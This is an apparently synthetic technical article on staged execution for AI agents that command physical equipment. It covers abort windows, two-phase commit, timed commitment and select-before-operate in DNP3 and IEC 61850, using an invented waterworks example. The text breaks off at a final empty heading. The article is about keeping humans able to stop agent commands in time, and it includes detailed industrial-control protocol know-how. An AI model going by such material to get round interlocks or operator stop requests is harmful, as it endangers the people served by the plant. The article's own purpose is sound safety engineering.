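# Commit points, abort windows and staged execution for agents issuing physical commands

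## From command to physical effect

An AI agent is software in which a model, now usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions provided by other programs. Most tools search for information or edit files, but some command machines, so a line of generated text can close a valve, move a robot arm or add a chemical to drinking water. The systems that receive these commands are called operational technology. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, uses the term for programmable systems that detect or cause direct changes in the physical environment.

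A physical command takes effect after a delay, which may be a few milliseconds or twenty minutes. During part of that delay, an operator or another program can often still cancel the command. In staged execution, the designer deliberately uses the delay by splitting an action into steps, such as prepare, check and release, so that someone can abandon it before anything physical happens. Most of the techniques for doing this are older than language models and come from databases, power grids and chemical plants. How well they carry over to commands from an AI agent is a fairly new question.

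AI systems already set machines in motion. On 8 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars along waypoints planned by a generative model, and two days later it drove another 246 metres, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. At a water purification plant in Daejeon, South Korea, an AI system sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes suspended dirt clump together, based on the turbidity, acidity and temperature of the raw water. The system began full operation in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

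Neither case involves an agent with unrestricted control of a plant. Engineers checked the rover's commands before sending them, and the Daejeon system adjusts a single chemical. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, recommends limiting AI's active control of operational technology unless a human is in the loop. It cites safety and latency, since an AI system may be too slow for a plant's timing requirements. It describes language models as typically running on business networks, several levels above the machines, but researchers have placed them much closer.

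### The chain from tool call to machine

*PLCBench* (2026), which tests what agents can do to a physical process once they have access to its controllers, describes an agent that works in turns. In each turn, the model selects one action, a program called the runner validates and executes it, and the result returns as an observation that informs the next choice. The model produces only text. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, explains how that text becomes an operation. Software parses it into a structured format that the next system accepts, and a digital twin, a software counterpart that stays synchronised with the plant, exposes the functions that operate the equipment.

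*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain from command to physical effect in a simulated factory that places wooden blocks on plates and moves the plates around a hexagonal conveyor. To move a plate, the agent calls a tool on a server built on the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting language models to outside functions. The server translates the call into a method call in OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machines, and the conveyor module carries it out. The agent receives the tool's name, description and input format, while the machine's network address stays on the server. A separate program removes any tool that the factory's current state rules out from the agent's list, so the agent cannot order the inspection of a plate that has not been loaded.

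In a real plant, the machine's end of this chain is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a short cycle of reading the sensors, computing, and sending new commands to the actuators. Actuators are the parts that act on the process, such as the motor on a valve. A command that arrives just after the controller has read its inputs waits until the next cycle, usually for a very short time.

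*Supervisory Control* (Ahmad, 2026) traces a command through a power plant. An operator selects a circuit breaker on a screen and confirms the operation in a dialogue window. The workstation sends the command to a supervisory server, the server sends it to a controller, and the controller switches on one channel of an output card. That channel drives a relay, whose contacts operate the high-voltage equipment. Along the way, the command must pass checks on the user's authority and several interlocks, which are wired or programmed conditions that block an operation. If an agent replaces the operator, its commands still go through the same relays and interlocks, with the same delays.

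At the end of Ahmad's chain, a two-digit status signal travels back to the screen. The code 01 means on, 10 means off, and 00 or 11 means something is wrong. The control system also sets a time limit for the expected status to appear. This return signal matters because a reply from software is poor evidence that anything has moved. Köhle and colleagues tested this by breaking one segment of a simulated conveyor, so that the command to move a plate returned success while the plate stayed put. A team of agents under a central coordinator worked around the fault in all ten runs. Agents that only messaged one another did so in five, and a single agent in charge of the whole factory did so in four. A waterworks could have the same problem if its log recorded a valve as closed while it was still open.

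### One command on a timeline

The waterworks and figures in this example are invented. A main has sprung a leak, and the agent that runs the district's water supply must close the main valve, which takes 60 seconds to close fully. The agent must also start a standby pump to supply the district by another route, and dose the pumped water with chlorine. The dosed water reaches the first customer after 20 minutes. The utility has programmed its controllers to hold every command for 30 seconds before releasing it to the equipment.

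| Stage | Closing the main valve | Dosing chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 0 s: the agent calls the tool | 0 s: the agent calls the tool |
| Queued | 0 to 30 s: the controller holds the command | 0 to 30 s: the controller holds the command |
| Committed | 30 s: the hold ends | 30 s: the hold ends |
| Begins to act | just after 30 s: the valve starts to travel | just after 30 s: chlorine enters the water |
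| Finishes | about 90 s: the main is shut | about 20 minutes later: dosed water reaches the first customer |

The third row marks the commit point, the moment after which no available stop request can prevent the effect. The table puts it at 30 seconds, which is correct if the effect in question is the valve moving at all or any chlorine entering the water. Other effects have other commit points, so it helps to look at the software, the device and the process separately.

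In software, the commit point comes when the tool server has passed the command on and can no longer withdraw it. The Model Context Protocol lets a client cancel a request in progress, but under its specification the cancellation may arrive after the server has finished processing, and the server may ignore it if the request "cannot be cancelled". A client that has waited too long for a reply should cancel the request, stop waiting and ignore any response that arrives later. This is harmless for a database query, but a valve that takes 60 seconds to close can easily exceed the client's timeout. The agent then has the request recorded as cancelled while the valve is still closing, and it ignores any later response reporting the result.

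How long a command can still be stopped varies greatly between devices. A circuit breaker opens or closes in a fraction of a second, so its commit point nearly coincides with the closing of the relay. The waterworks valve is slower. If its controller accepts a stop in mid-travel, the operator has until shortly before the 90-second mark to prevent the main from shutting completely, although pressure downstream will have begun to fall well before that.

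A physical process continues on its own schedule after a command starts it. No command to the dosing equipment can remove chlorine that has already entered the water, but a crew that can shut a valve further along the pipe still has most of 20 minutes to keep an overdose from reaching the first customer. Without such a valve, or anyone to close it, the commit point for that effect moves back to the start of dosing. A commit point therefore depends on the particular effect and the means available to stop it, and a plant's claim to have "an abort function" is not very informative unless it specifies both.

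### The abort window

The abort window, W, is the time between issuing a command and its commit point. A stop succeeds only if everything that has to happen beforehand fits inside it:

D + H + N + R < W

D is the detection time, from when the command is issued until a person or a monitoring program notices a problem. H is the time to decide what to do. N is the time the stop request takes to reach the device, and R is the time the device then takes to respond. Because the commit point lies at the device, a stop request does not count until it takes effect there.

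In the waterworks, W is 30 seconds. Suppose a wrong command to the valve appears on the operator's screen after 8 seconds, the operator takes 15 seconds to decide, the stop request takes 1 second to reach the controller, and the controller takes 2 seconds to drop the command. The total is 26 seconds, so the stop succeeds with 4 seconds to spare. If the operator takes 25 seconds to decide, the total is 36 seconds, and the valve has been moving for 6 seconds when the stop takes effect. Rearranging the inequality shows that the operator's decision time, H, must be less than W − D − N − R, which is 19 seconds here.

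That is not much time for somebody to read an alarm, work out what the agent was trying to do and judge whether stopping it is worse than letting it continue. Stopping it may be worse, since some processes cannot be halted at once without harm. CISA also warns that AI may produce alarm errors, which distract operators and add to their mental load. In the inequality, false alarms lengthen both D and H.

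The stop request's travel time, N, can take up the entire abort window, W. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* points out that by the time a new instruction arrives, the rover has already acted on the previous one. Measured from the moment of sending, the window is about twenty minutes, but a stop request takes just as long to arrive, which leaves no time for D, H and R. A slower link lengthens W and N equally, so it gives the sender no extra time to stop the command. Adding a hold helps, either on board before the rover acts or on Earth before anyone transmits.

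The inequality covers one command, and agents rarely issue just one. In the easiest task that Köhle and colleagues set, an order for five identical blocks, the coordinated team made 18 tool calls in an average of 71 seconds, or roughly one every four seconds. At that pace, an agent would issue about seven more commands during the first command's 30-second hold. Each command has its own abort window, and a stop request that names only the valve leaves the pump and chlorine commands in the queue. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, Gleb Tsipursky's November 2026 guest column in Water Online, states the requirement in its title.

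### Actions that nobody can undo

Missing the window would matter less if people could reverse every action afterwards. The standard vocabulary for reversing actions comes from database research, in Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981). A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect, in which case the transaction commits, or leave no effect, in which case it aborts. The usual example is a bank transfer, where the debit should not happen without the credit. Aborting requires distinguishing actions that can be undone from those that can't, and Gray sorted actions into three classes.

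Unprotected actions do not need to be undone. Gray's examples are operations on temporary files and the sending of intermediate messages. Protected actions can be undone, and must be if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database changes are protected actions. The system logs the old and new values of each record, and to abort a transaction it works back through the log, restoring the old values. Real actions cannot be undone once done. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

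Gray illustrated the difference with Theseus, who used a ball of string as a log. Theseus could undo his journey into the Labyrinth by following the string back, but he could not undo the death of the Minotaur, which "was not a protected object". In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, a later interview in Dr. Dobb's, he gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal, firing a missile and handing over a dollar bill. Asking for the dollar back is another action. Gray called such follow-up actions compensating, and they offset the first action without erasing it.

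The waterworks agent takes actions in all three classes. Drafting its plan is unprotected. Reserving the standby pump in the maintenance schedule is protected, because the scheduling software can delete the reservation and restore the earlier entry. Starting the pump, dosing chlorine and closing the valve are all real, but some are easier to reverse than others. The valve can reopen within minutes, and closing it may have little effect beyond a spell of low pressure, whereas chlorine stays in the pipe until it is flushed out or people drink it. Anyone deciding how long to hold a command to a machine needs to distinguish between such actions, which Gray had no need to do because a database defers all real actions until the transaction commits.

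Gray also counted committing a transaction as a real action. In a database, commitment is a log entry, and the designers decide when the system writes it. At the waterworks, the designers choose the length of the hold, but much of the remaining timing depends on the valve's travel time and the flow of water through the pipe.

### Five designs

Different engineering fields favour different solutions to this problem. Database engineers favour two-phase commit, in which every participant first guarantees that it can act and a coordinator then tells either all of them to act or none. Industrial control engineers, especially in electricity supply, commonly use a two-step command, in which one message selects and reserves a device and a second operates it. The operator can cancel between the two. Designers of long-running business software pair each step with a compensating one, because some steps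 will be complete before a later one fails. Simulation and spaceflight engineers rely on dry runs, which test commands without producing the real effect. Before the Perseverance drives, the team at NASA JPL ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Safety engineers in the process and machinery industries prefer protective equipment that works whatever the agent does, and whether or not anybody sends a stop request in time.

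## Two-phase commit for physical devices

Suppose an agent at a waterworks has to close the main valve, start the standby pump and start the chlorine doser. If the valve closes but the pump does not start, the district has no water, and if only the doser fails, customers get water without chlorine. An agent that issues the commands one after another may learn of a failure only when another machine is already moving. Two-phase commit avoids this by requiring every device to report that it is ready before any of them acts. If one device does not, the valve, the pump and the doser all stay as they were.

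The case for two-phase commit is strongest where completing only part of an action is worse than doing nothing. It also lets the pump's own controller do the check, which helps because the controller has readings from the motor and the suction pipe that the agent may never have seen. Because all three commands depend on one decision recorded in one log, a stop request that arrives before that decision cancels them all, and nobody has to name each one. The extra messages take a few seconds at most, which matters little for a valve that needs 60 seconds to close.

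### The messages in order

*Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's database textbook (1987), describes the protocol for one coordinator and any number of participants. The coordinator and each participant keep their own logs on storage that survives a crash. At the waterworks, the participants are the controllers of the valve, pump and doser, and the coordinator is a small program that receives the agent's request.

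1. Prepare: the coordinator writes the participants' names in its log and asks each of them to vote.
2. Vote: a controller that can carry out its command writes a yes in its own log and then sends it. A controller that cannot do so votes no and drops the command at once.
3. Decision: if every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its log. If any vote is no, or fails to arrive in time, it writes an abort record.
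4. Commit or abort: the coordinator sends the decision to every controller that voted yes, and each one logs it and carries it out.
5. Acknowledgement: each controller reports that it has carried out the decision. Until all the reports are in, at least one log must keep the record, so that a controller recovering from a crash can still find out what to do.

Gray compared this to a wedding, where the minister pronounces the couple married only after both have said "I do".

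The coordinator must log a commit before sending it, and the pump's controller must do the same with its yes vote. If the coordinator sent a commit before logging it and then crashed, when it restarted, it would find no decision in its log and would abort, even though the valve was already closing. If the controller sent its vote before logging it, a crash could erase its record of the vote, and it might then abort a transaction that the coordinator had already committed.

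Suppose the pump's motor is still too hot from its last run. Within two seconds, the valve and doser controllers vote yes and the pump controller votes no. The coordinator logs an abort and tells the other two controllers to drop their commands. The leak continues, but the district still has water and the agent can look for another route. If the agent had sent three separate commands, the valve and the doser would have accepted theirs, and the main would have shut with no replacement supply unless somebody cancelled the commands during the 30-second hold.

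### What a yes vote gives up

A participant can abort at any time and for any reason until it votes yes. After that, it can't, because the coordinator may already have counted the vote and told the other devices to act. Bernstein and colleagues call the time between voting yes and learning the decision the uncertainty period. Whether a participant is in this period determines what it may do about a missing message.

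| Missing message | Program that is waiting | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A controller that has not voted | Abort on its own |
| Vote | The coordinator | Abort, and tell every controller that voted yes |
| Commit or abort | A controller that has voted yes | Ask the others, and otherwise wait |

The last row shows the protocol's best-known weakness, which database researchers call blocking. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) gives an example with three sites, in which the coordinator and the second site crash after the third has voted yes. The coordinator may have sent a commit to the second site just before crashing, and the second site may have acted on it, or one of them may have aborted. The third site cannot tell which happened, so it must wait until one of the others recovers.

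A waiting controller can sometimes learn the outcome by querying the other participants. If the valve's controller has received the decision, it can pass it on to the pump's. If it has not voted yet, it can abort, and the pump's controller can then abort too. But if every controller within reach has voted yes and received no decision, they must all wait. Bernstein and colleagues state that any atomic commit protocol can block a participant if communication can fail or if all the sites can crash at once.

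They also remark that blocking is rare enough in most applications that it isn't a big problem. Blocking in a database keeps some records locked, but at the waterworks it keeps the standby pump reserved during a leak. An operator who frees the pump by hand may contradict a commit that has already closed the valve.

Blocking is one reason not to make the agent the coordinator. Another is that the protocol assumes a program either works correctly or stops, which Bernstein and colleagues concede is an idealisation even for ordinary computers. A language model fits this assumption badly. It may spend a minute composing its next action while three controllers wait, or it may announce a commit without counting the votes, a task that a short conventional program can do reliably.

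The vote also does not check the agent's judgement. A yes from the pump's controller means only that the pump can start. If the agent has the wrong street for the leak, all three controllers will still vote yes.

### Real actions wait for the decision

A database participant can do most of its work before the vote because it can still undo that work. Real actions can't be undone, so they have to wait. Under Gray's scheme, the system only lists them in a log until the transaction commits. After the commit record is written, the recovery software performs each listed action for the first time. Atomix and Cordon, two recent runtimes for AI agents, likewise handle each effect according to how reversible it is.

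If the software crashes partway through the list, it may not be clear after a restart which actions it had completed. Gray therefore gave each deferred action a name, such as a sequence number, so that the system can discard repeats. Suppose command 4117 is to add two litres of chlorine solution, and the doser's acknowledgement is lost. The coordinator sends 4117 again. The doser's controller finds that number among its completed commands and acknowledges it without dosing again.

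The controller next to the machine has to make this check, because a duplicate can arise anywhere upstream. The agent itself is a likely source, since it may call the tool again after a timeout. The second call must carry the same number as the first, or the doser will treat it as a new order.

A power cut between dosing and recording the number can still cause an error. If the controller doses first, it will dose again after restarting, and if it records the number first, it will not dose at all. Lowell, Chandra and Chen ran into the same difficulty in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (2000), which studies how an operating system can hide crashes from users. Their definition of correct recovery permits repeated output, because ruling it out is very hard and users can probably overlook it. That is reasonable for text on a screen, but for a doser it is safer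 to express the command as a target, such as a total of 12 litres on the dosing meter. After a restart, the controller can then read the meter and add only what is missing.

### Output that the system cannot take back

In rollback recovery, a program saves its state at intervals, and after a crash it returns to a saved state and continues from there. Other programs can roll back with it, but printers and cash machines cannot. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes this as the output commit problem. Before sending output to the outside world, a system must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Otherwise it might restart from a point before it sent a command to close a valve, and carry on as though the valve were still open.

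Lowell and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that flips a coin, prints heads and crashes. It goes back to the moment before the flip, flips again and prints tails. Either result alone would be correct, but no correct run prints both. Their Save-work rule requires a program to save every unpredictable event that leads to a visible output before that output appears. Unpredictable events include reading a clock, receiving a message and taking input from a user.

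Almost every step taken by an agent built on a language model is partly unpredictable, since models usually choose their words partly at random and each new prompt may contain fresh sensor readings. Suppose the agent responds to a leak by ordering one valve closed, then crashes and restarts from a state saved a minute earlier. It may now choose a different valve for the same leak, and with both valves shut, the standby supply may be blocked. The software that runs the agent can prevent this by saving the readings and the exact command before sending the command. After a restart, it uses the saved command instead of asking the model again.

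Lowell and colleagues measured a modest slowdown of 0 to 12 per cent from saving state in several real applications. But saving protects only programs that simply stop. If a bug has corrupted a program's state, saving that state preserves the corruption, and the program fails again after it recovers. Lowell and colleagues found that for more than 90 per cent of application faults, a program could not both save enough to keep its output consistent and discard enough to escape the fault. Similarly, if an agent has misread the map of the pipes, restoring its saved state also restores the misreading.

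### The pump's link fails

Now suppose all three controllers vote yes. Two seconds after its first message, the coordinator logs a commit and sends it out. The commit reaches the valve and the doser a second later. The valve's controller holds the command for the usual 30 seconds, so the valve starts to move at 33 seconds and is fully shut at 93. The pump's only network link failed just after its controller voted yes, so the controller can neither receive the decision nor ask for it, and it waits. Meanwhile the doser adds chlorine to water that is not moving, unless a separate flow switch prevents it.

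The district has lost its supply, which is the outcome the vote was meant to prevent. Yet the protocol has worked correctly. Bernstein and colleagues define correctness by five conditions:

1. All participants that reach a decision reach the same one.
2. No participant reverses its decision.
3. A commit requires a yes from everyone.
4. If everyone votes yes and nothing fails, the decision is to commit.
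5. Once all failures are repaired, and provided no new ones occur for long enough, everyone eventually reaches a decision.

The waterworks has violated none of these conditions. They set no deadline or order, and "decision" means a log entry, which a controller can make before its machine has moved. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) allows participants to enter the committed state in any order. A database can tolerate this because it hides half-finished changes from other users, but a waterworks cannot stop customers from turning on their taps between the valve closing and the pump starting.

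The fifth condition causes trouble when the link is restored. If an engineer restores it after 40 minutes, the pump's controller will request the decision, receive a commit and start the pump. By then a crew may have repaired the leak and reopened the main. An expiry time on the commit would prevent the late start, but the pump's controller would then abort a transaction that the valve's controller had committed, violating the first condition.

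The 30-second hold could leave time to cancel the valve's command if the pump's controller misses the commit. If controllers acknowledge a commit as soon as it arrives, the coordinator can detect within a few seconds that the pump's controller has not replied, while the valve's commit point is still nearly half a minute away. But the second condition bars the coordinator from reversing its logged decision, so the stop request has to come from outside the protocol. Whoever sends it must also guess whether the pump's controller received the commit. If only the acknowledgement was lost, the pump is about to start, and cancelling the valve's command will send some of the pumped water out through the leak. At this waterworks, that is a less serious mistake than letting the valve move when the pump will not start.

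### A vote about a changing process

Even with a working link, a device that votes yes may be unable to commit. A database participant votes yes once it has saved its new values, and after that little short of a destroyed disk can stop it from committing. Locks keep other transactions from changing the same records in the meantime. A pump's controller can also lock out competing commands, much as select-before-operate does in industrial control, but the water level in the well, the motor's temperature or the mains voltage could still change after the vote and stop the pump from running.

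The pump's yes is therefore a forecast, and it becomes less reliable the longer the commit takes to arrive. Gray wrote that two-phase commit is intended to minimise the time during which a participant cannot abort on its own. With machines, the forecast's declining reliability is a second reason to keep that time short.

Doing some of the physical work before the vote improves the forecast. *Timed Atomic Commitment* (Davidson, Lee and Wolfe, 1991) describes two robot arms that must lift a container together. Each arm votes yes only after it has gripped the container, and lets go if the decision is to abort. Similarly, the waterworks could start the pump first, circulate the water back to its source, and have the controller vote yes once the flow is steady. An abort would then waste a few minutes of electricity. Some physical effects have no halfway state like this to prepare.

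### Why more acknowledgements do not help

Adding messages, so that the valve's controller confirms that the pump's controller has confirmed, and so on, cannot solve the problem of the failed link. The two generals problem shows why. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if both attack. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without a reply. The second replies but will not move without confirmation that the reply arrived.

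If some fixed exchange of messages could settle the matter, there would be a shortest one. The messenger carrying its last message might be captured, so the plan would have to succeed even if that message never arrived. But then the last message would be unnecessary and a shorter exchange would do, which is a contradiction, so no fixed exchange can settle the matter.

The valve and the pump face the two generals' problem if each should act only when the other will. Two-phase commit is consistent with that impossibility result because it sets no time limit and lets a participant wait for as long as the link is down. Davidson and colleagues conclude that if messages can be lost or processors can fail, no protocol can guarantee that all the devices commit, or all abort, by a deadline.

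### Surviving a crashed coordinator

A crashed coordinator is easier to handle than a failed link, and researchers have two main solutions. The older is three-phase commit, which Skeen derived from a theorem about when participants block. According to the theorem, a protocol never blocks its working sites if no site is ever in a state where others could have either committed or aborted, and no site has committed while another still lacks proof that everyone voted yes. In two-phase commit, a participant that has voted yes and is waiting for the decision violates both conditions.

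Three-phase commit therefore adds a step. If every participant votes yes, the coordinator sends a "pre-commit" message to tell them that the vote was unanimous, and sends the commit only after they have acknowledged it. If the coordinator crashes, the surviving participants choose a replacement. If the replacement has received the pre-commit, it brings the others to the same state and then commits. Otherwise it aborts, which is safe because no participant can have committed yet.

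Skeen assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which sites have crashed, which isn't true at the waterworks. If the pump's controller were cut off before the pre-commit arrived, it would treat every other site as crashed and abort. The coordinator would treat the pump as crashed and commit the rest, so the valve would close. Two-phase commit left the pump's controller waiting, but three-phase commit lets it make the wrong decision. Bernstein and colleagues describe a second version that tolerates broken links by relying on a majority of sites, but it can still block. They noted in 1987 that nobody used three-phase commit in practice.

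The other answer is to stop relying on a single coordinator's log. Mohan, Strong and Finkelstein (1983), in *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery*, made recovery faster by replacing the protocol's second phase with Byzantine agreement, which holds even if some computers send false messages. Gray and Lamport later developed Paxos Commit, which stores the votes on 2F + 1 programs called acceptors and keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do. A controller's vote counts once a majority of the acceptors have stored it. A program called the leader collects the results and announces the decision. If the leader crashes, another can work out the decision from any majority of the acceptors, and even two leaders active at once cannot reach different decisions.

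To survive one failure, the waterworks would need three acceptors on separate computers. By Gray and Lamport's formulas, a commit among three devices would then take 12 messages, compared with 8 for two-phase commit. If the system tolerates no failures (F = 0), it has only one acceptor and the protocol reduces to two-phase commit. Adding acceptors would be inexpensive for a utility that already runs redundant servers, and is probably worth doing. It would not help if the pump's link failed, because all three acceptors could hold the decision to start the pump and still be unable to reach its controller.

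### Adding deadlines

Davidson and colleagues designed timed atomic commitment to handle deadlines that pass with the work half done. In their example, two robot arms have ten seconds to remove a defective container of chemicals from a moving conveyor belt. The outcome is a commit if both arms lift it in time and an abort if neither lifts. After an abort, the belt can stop safely while somebody removes the container. A container lifted halfway may spill or hit the next one, so there is a third outcome, called an exception, which means that at least one device has failed to report a completed action by the deadline. Some devices may have committed while others are in exception, but one device never commits while another aborts.

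Putting a single time limit on two-phase commit would not be enough, because the coordinator might decide just before the limit and leave no time for the machines to act. The protocol instead works backwards from the overall deadline, T, to set a deadline for each phase. In simplified form, let m be the longest time a message can take, c the largest difference between two clocks, and a the time that the slowest device needs to act. Let d be the time the coordinator needs to count the votes, and f the time it needs to process the final reports. Then:

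completion deadline = T − (f + m + c)

decision deadline = completion deadline − (a + m + c)

vote deadline = decision deadline − (d + m + c)

The valve at the waterworks needs 90 seconds, 30 for the hold and 60 for travel. If the other four quantities are one second each and T is 120 seconds, the controllers must vote by 22 seconds, the coordinator must decide by 25, and each device must finish and send its report by 117. The shortest deadline that guarantees a chance to commit is 99 seconds plus the time the slowest controller needs to work out its vote. Before voting yes, a controller must also reserve the time it needs on its equipment, so that another job does not delay it after the decision.

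The deadlines make some lost messages harmless. If a request to vote or a vote is lost, the coordinator aborts before any device has moved. If a decision or a final report is lost, as with the pump's commit, the result is an exception. At 120 seconds the coordinator has a report from the valve but none from the pump, so it declares an exception and calls for recovery. This is better than waiting indefinitely, but by then the valve has been shut for 27 seconds. In the robot example, the belt's controller responds to an exception by stopping the whole system and alerting the operator. That works for a conveyor, which can stand still until somebody comes, but not for a district's water supply, which cannot be interrupted for long.

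The waterworks could make better use of its 30-second hold if it stopped requiring the pump and valve to always reach the same decision. The valve's controller would carry out the held command to close only if it received a message during the hold that the pump was delivering steady flow. If the link failed, the valve would stay open. The two generals problem still applies, since the pump may be running when its message is lost, and water would then keep leaking. But a lost message could no longer cause the main to be closed while the pump was idle.

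## Two-step commands and cancellation windows in industrial control

On a power grid, closing the wrong switch can put voltage on a line that somebody is repairing, so control engineers seldom let a single message operate a switch. In select-before-operate, the first message selects the device without moving it, and a second message operates it. IECSA's *Data Acquisition and Control (DAC) Use Case*, a description of how power companies command their field equipment, lists this procedure as the safety mechanism for most switch commands.

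The engineering argument for two-step commands is that a selection is easy to abandon. While the device is selected, its controller can check the command and the operator can see which symbol has lit up on the screen. If something is wrong, the operator drops the command and has nothing to undo. The procedure needs no coordinator or shared log. If the program that made the selection crashes, a timer releases the device, whereas a controller that has voted yes in two-phase commit may have to wait until the link returns.

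### Select and operate in DNP3

Many electricity and water utilities use the DNP3 protocol to command remote sites. Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations*, the guide to a program that sends such commands, describes the exchange between a client and a device. At the waterworks, the client would be a conventional program that sends commands for the agent, and the device would be the valve's controller.

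1. The client sends a select message with the valve's address, the operation and all its parameters.
2. The controller arms that output, starts a timer and returns a copy of the message.
3. The client compares the copy with the original, and goes no further if they differ.
4. If they match, the client sends an operate message with the same content.
5. The controller compares the operate with the select, and acts only if they match and the timer is still running.

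If the controller refuses, its reply contains a code for the reason. Here are some of the codes, with invented examples.

| Code | Reason for refusal | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operate arrived after the timer expired | The client stalled between the two messages |
| 2 | No matching select exists | The operate has a different valve's address |
| 7 | The device is under local control | A technician is working on the valve |
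| 9 | The sender lacks authorisation | The agent may run pumps but not valves |
| 10 | A local automatic process blocks the action | The well is too low for the pump to start |
| 12 | The value is out of range | The chlorine dose is above the permitted maximum |

Code 0 means the controller has accepted the request and has either started the action or queued it. Software Toolbox treats the final reply as confirmation that the operation succeeded, but code 0 cannot confirm that for a valve that still has 60 seconds to travel. The client can then poll the controller's outputs, but this only shows whether the controller switched its output on. To know where the valve is, a utility also needs a position sensor.

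To abandon a command after selecting the device, the client doesn't send the operate message, and the timer runs out. After sending the operate message, the client can send another that contains no operation but has its "clear" bit set, which cancels commands that the controller has queued or is processing. At the waterworks, an operator's stop button could send this second message during the 30-second hold. It can't replace an emergency stop because it travels over the same network as the command.

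A long abort window between select and operate is awkward in DNP3 because the next request after a select must be the operate. According to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), a help page for another control program, the software therefore stops polling the remote unit while a selection is pending. If the waterworks put its 30-second hold there, the operator would have to judge the command from readings up to 30 seconds old. Holding the command before the select avoids this, but any refusal then arrives only after the hold. Holding it after the operate, as the waterworks does, avoids both problems.

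### Reservation and feedback in IEC 61850

Under IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in electrical substations, selecting a device reserves it exclusively for one client. Suppose the standby pump draws its power through a circuit breaker that follows this standard. Once the agent's client has selected the breaker, the breaker's controller reserves it for that client until a time-out expires or the command ends, according to *IEC 61850 Control Model*, from the documentation for another control program, WinCC OA. Until then, the controller refuses requests from other clients.

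This prevents two operators from sending conflicting commands, but it can also lock out a supervisor. Under the rules in Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, only the client that selected a device can change the state of the selection, so a supervisor who sends a cancel from another console will also be refused. The supervisor's stop button has to work through the agent's own client, which must act on it whatever the agent is doing. The client must also record what it sent, because the cancel function in Inductive Automation's *system.iec61850.cancel* needs the same time stamp, originator and check settings as the select.

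The check settings are two bits in the client's message. One requests an interlocking check, and the other requests a synchrocheck, which confirms that the voltages on the two sides of a breaker are in step. WinCC OA lists all four combinations, including no check. The client should set these bits, because an agent that set them itself could turn off a check by mistake.

The standard offers "normal" and "enhanced" security, where "security" does not refer to protection against hacking. NettedAutomation (2015), a blog about the standard, suggests "Control with Confirmed Feedback" as a better name for enhanced security. With normal security, the client receives confirmation that the controller has accepted the command, but not that the breaker has moved. With enhanced security, the select message already includes the intended position, and the controller monitors the breaker and reports the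 result in a termination message.

*Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, a protective relay's manual, describes a successful breaker close. The client receives an acknowledgement of the operate command, then reports that the breaker is between positions and that it has closed, and finally a termination message. The relay then releases the reservation. If the breaker jams, the termination message reports a failure. A failure message like this would have helped the agents in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory, where a broken conveyor returned success.

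A controller can also reject commands based on where they come from. Each command has a label for its origin, with separate values for human operators and automatic programs at each of three levels: the equipment bay, the station and the remote control centre. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, set a controller to accept only bay-level commands and sent it commands from all three levels. It carried out those from the bay and blocked the rest. Their settings admit or exclude a whole level, so a setting that accepts commands from the remote operator also accepts them from an agent at the remote level. To block only the agent, a utility would have to place it at a different level or filter its commands before they reach the controller.

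### Direct operation

Direct operation skips the select step, so a single message sets the device in motion. It is the default in Software Toolbox's program because it halves the number of exchanges, which helps on a slow radio link. It also suits equipment that must react quickly. IECSA gives response times of 1 to 4 milliseconds for protection equipment, which leaves little time for a second exchange.

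Direct control does not reserve the device for one client, so, according to WinCC OA, it cannot prevent conflicts when several clients write at once. Ahmad describes one-step or two-step execution as a setting for each command, so engineers can use both in the same plant. A waterworks might use direct control to change a pump's speed by 1 per cent, which the agent can easily reverse, and select-before-operate for the main valve.

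### Mistakes that get through

Suppose the agent should close valve 12. If interference changes the address to 17 in transit, the returned copy will not match and the client will stop. If another operator has reserved valve 12, or an interlock check fails, the controller will reject the command. But if the agent has misread the map and believes that the leak is next to valve 17, it will select and then operate valve 17. The wrong valve will close because the messages match, the valve is free and the interlock checks pass.

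A human operator might have noticed the error when valve 17 lit up on the screen. That second look is a large part of the procedure's value to people, and it is lost when software sends the two messages back to back. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3* includes functions that select and operate in a single call. An agent that uses such a function still gets the checks on the message, but nobody gets a pause to reconsider. Giving the agent separate tools for selecting and operating restores the pause, if something makes the agent wait between them.

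Select-before-operate also does little to coordinate several devices. AVEVA notes that DNP3 allows only one select-and-operate sequence at a time on each remote unit, so if one unit controls the valve, pump and doser, the client cannot reserve all three before operating any. If each device has its own unit, the client can reserve all three first, but one selection may still expire after another device has begun to move. Selections time out so that a crash does not leave a device reserved, but this also makes them too weak to serve as yes votes.

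### Commands that wait for hours

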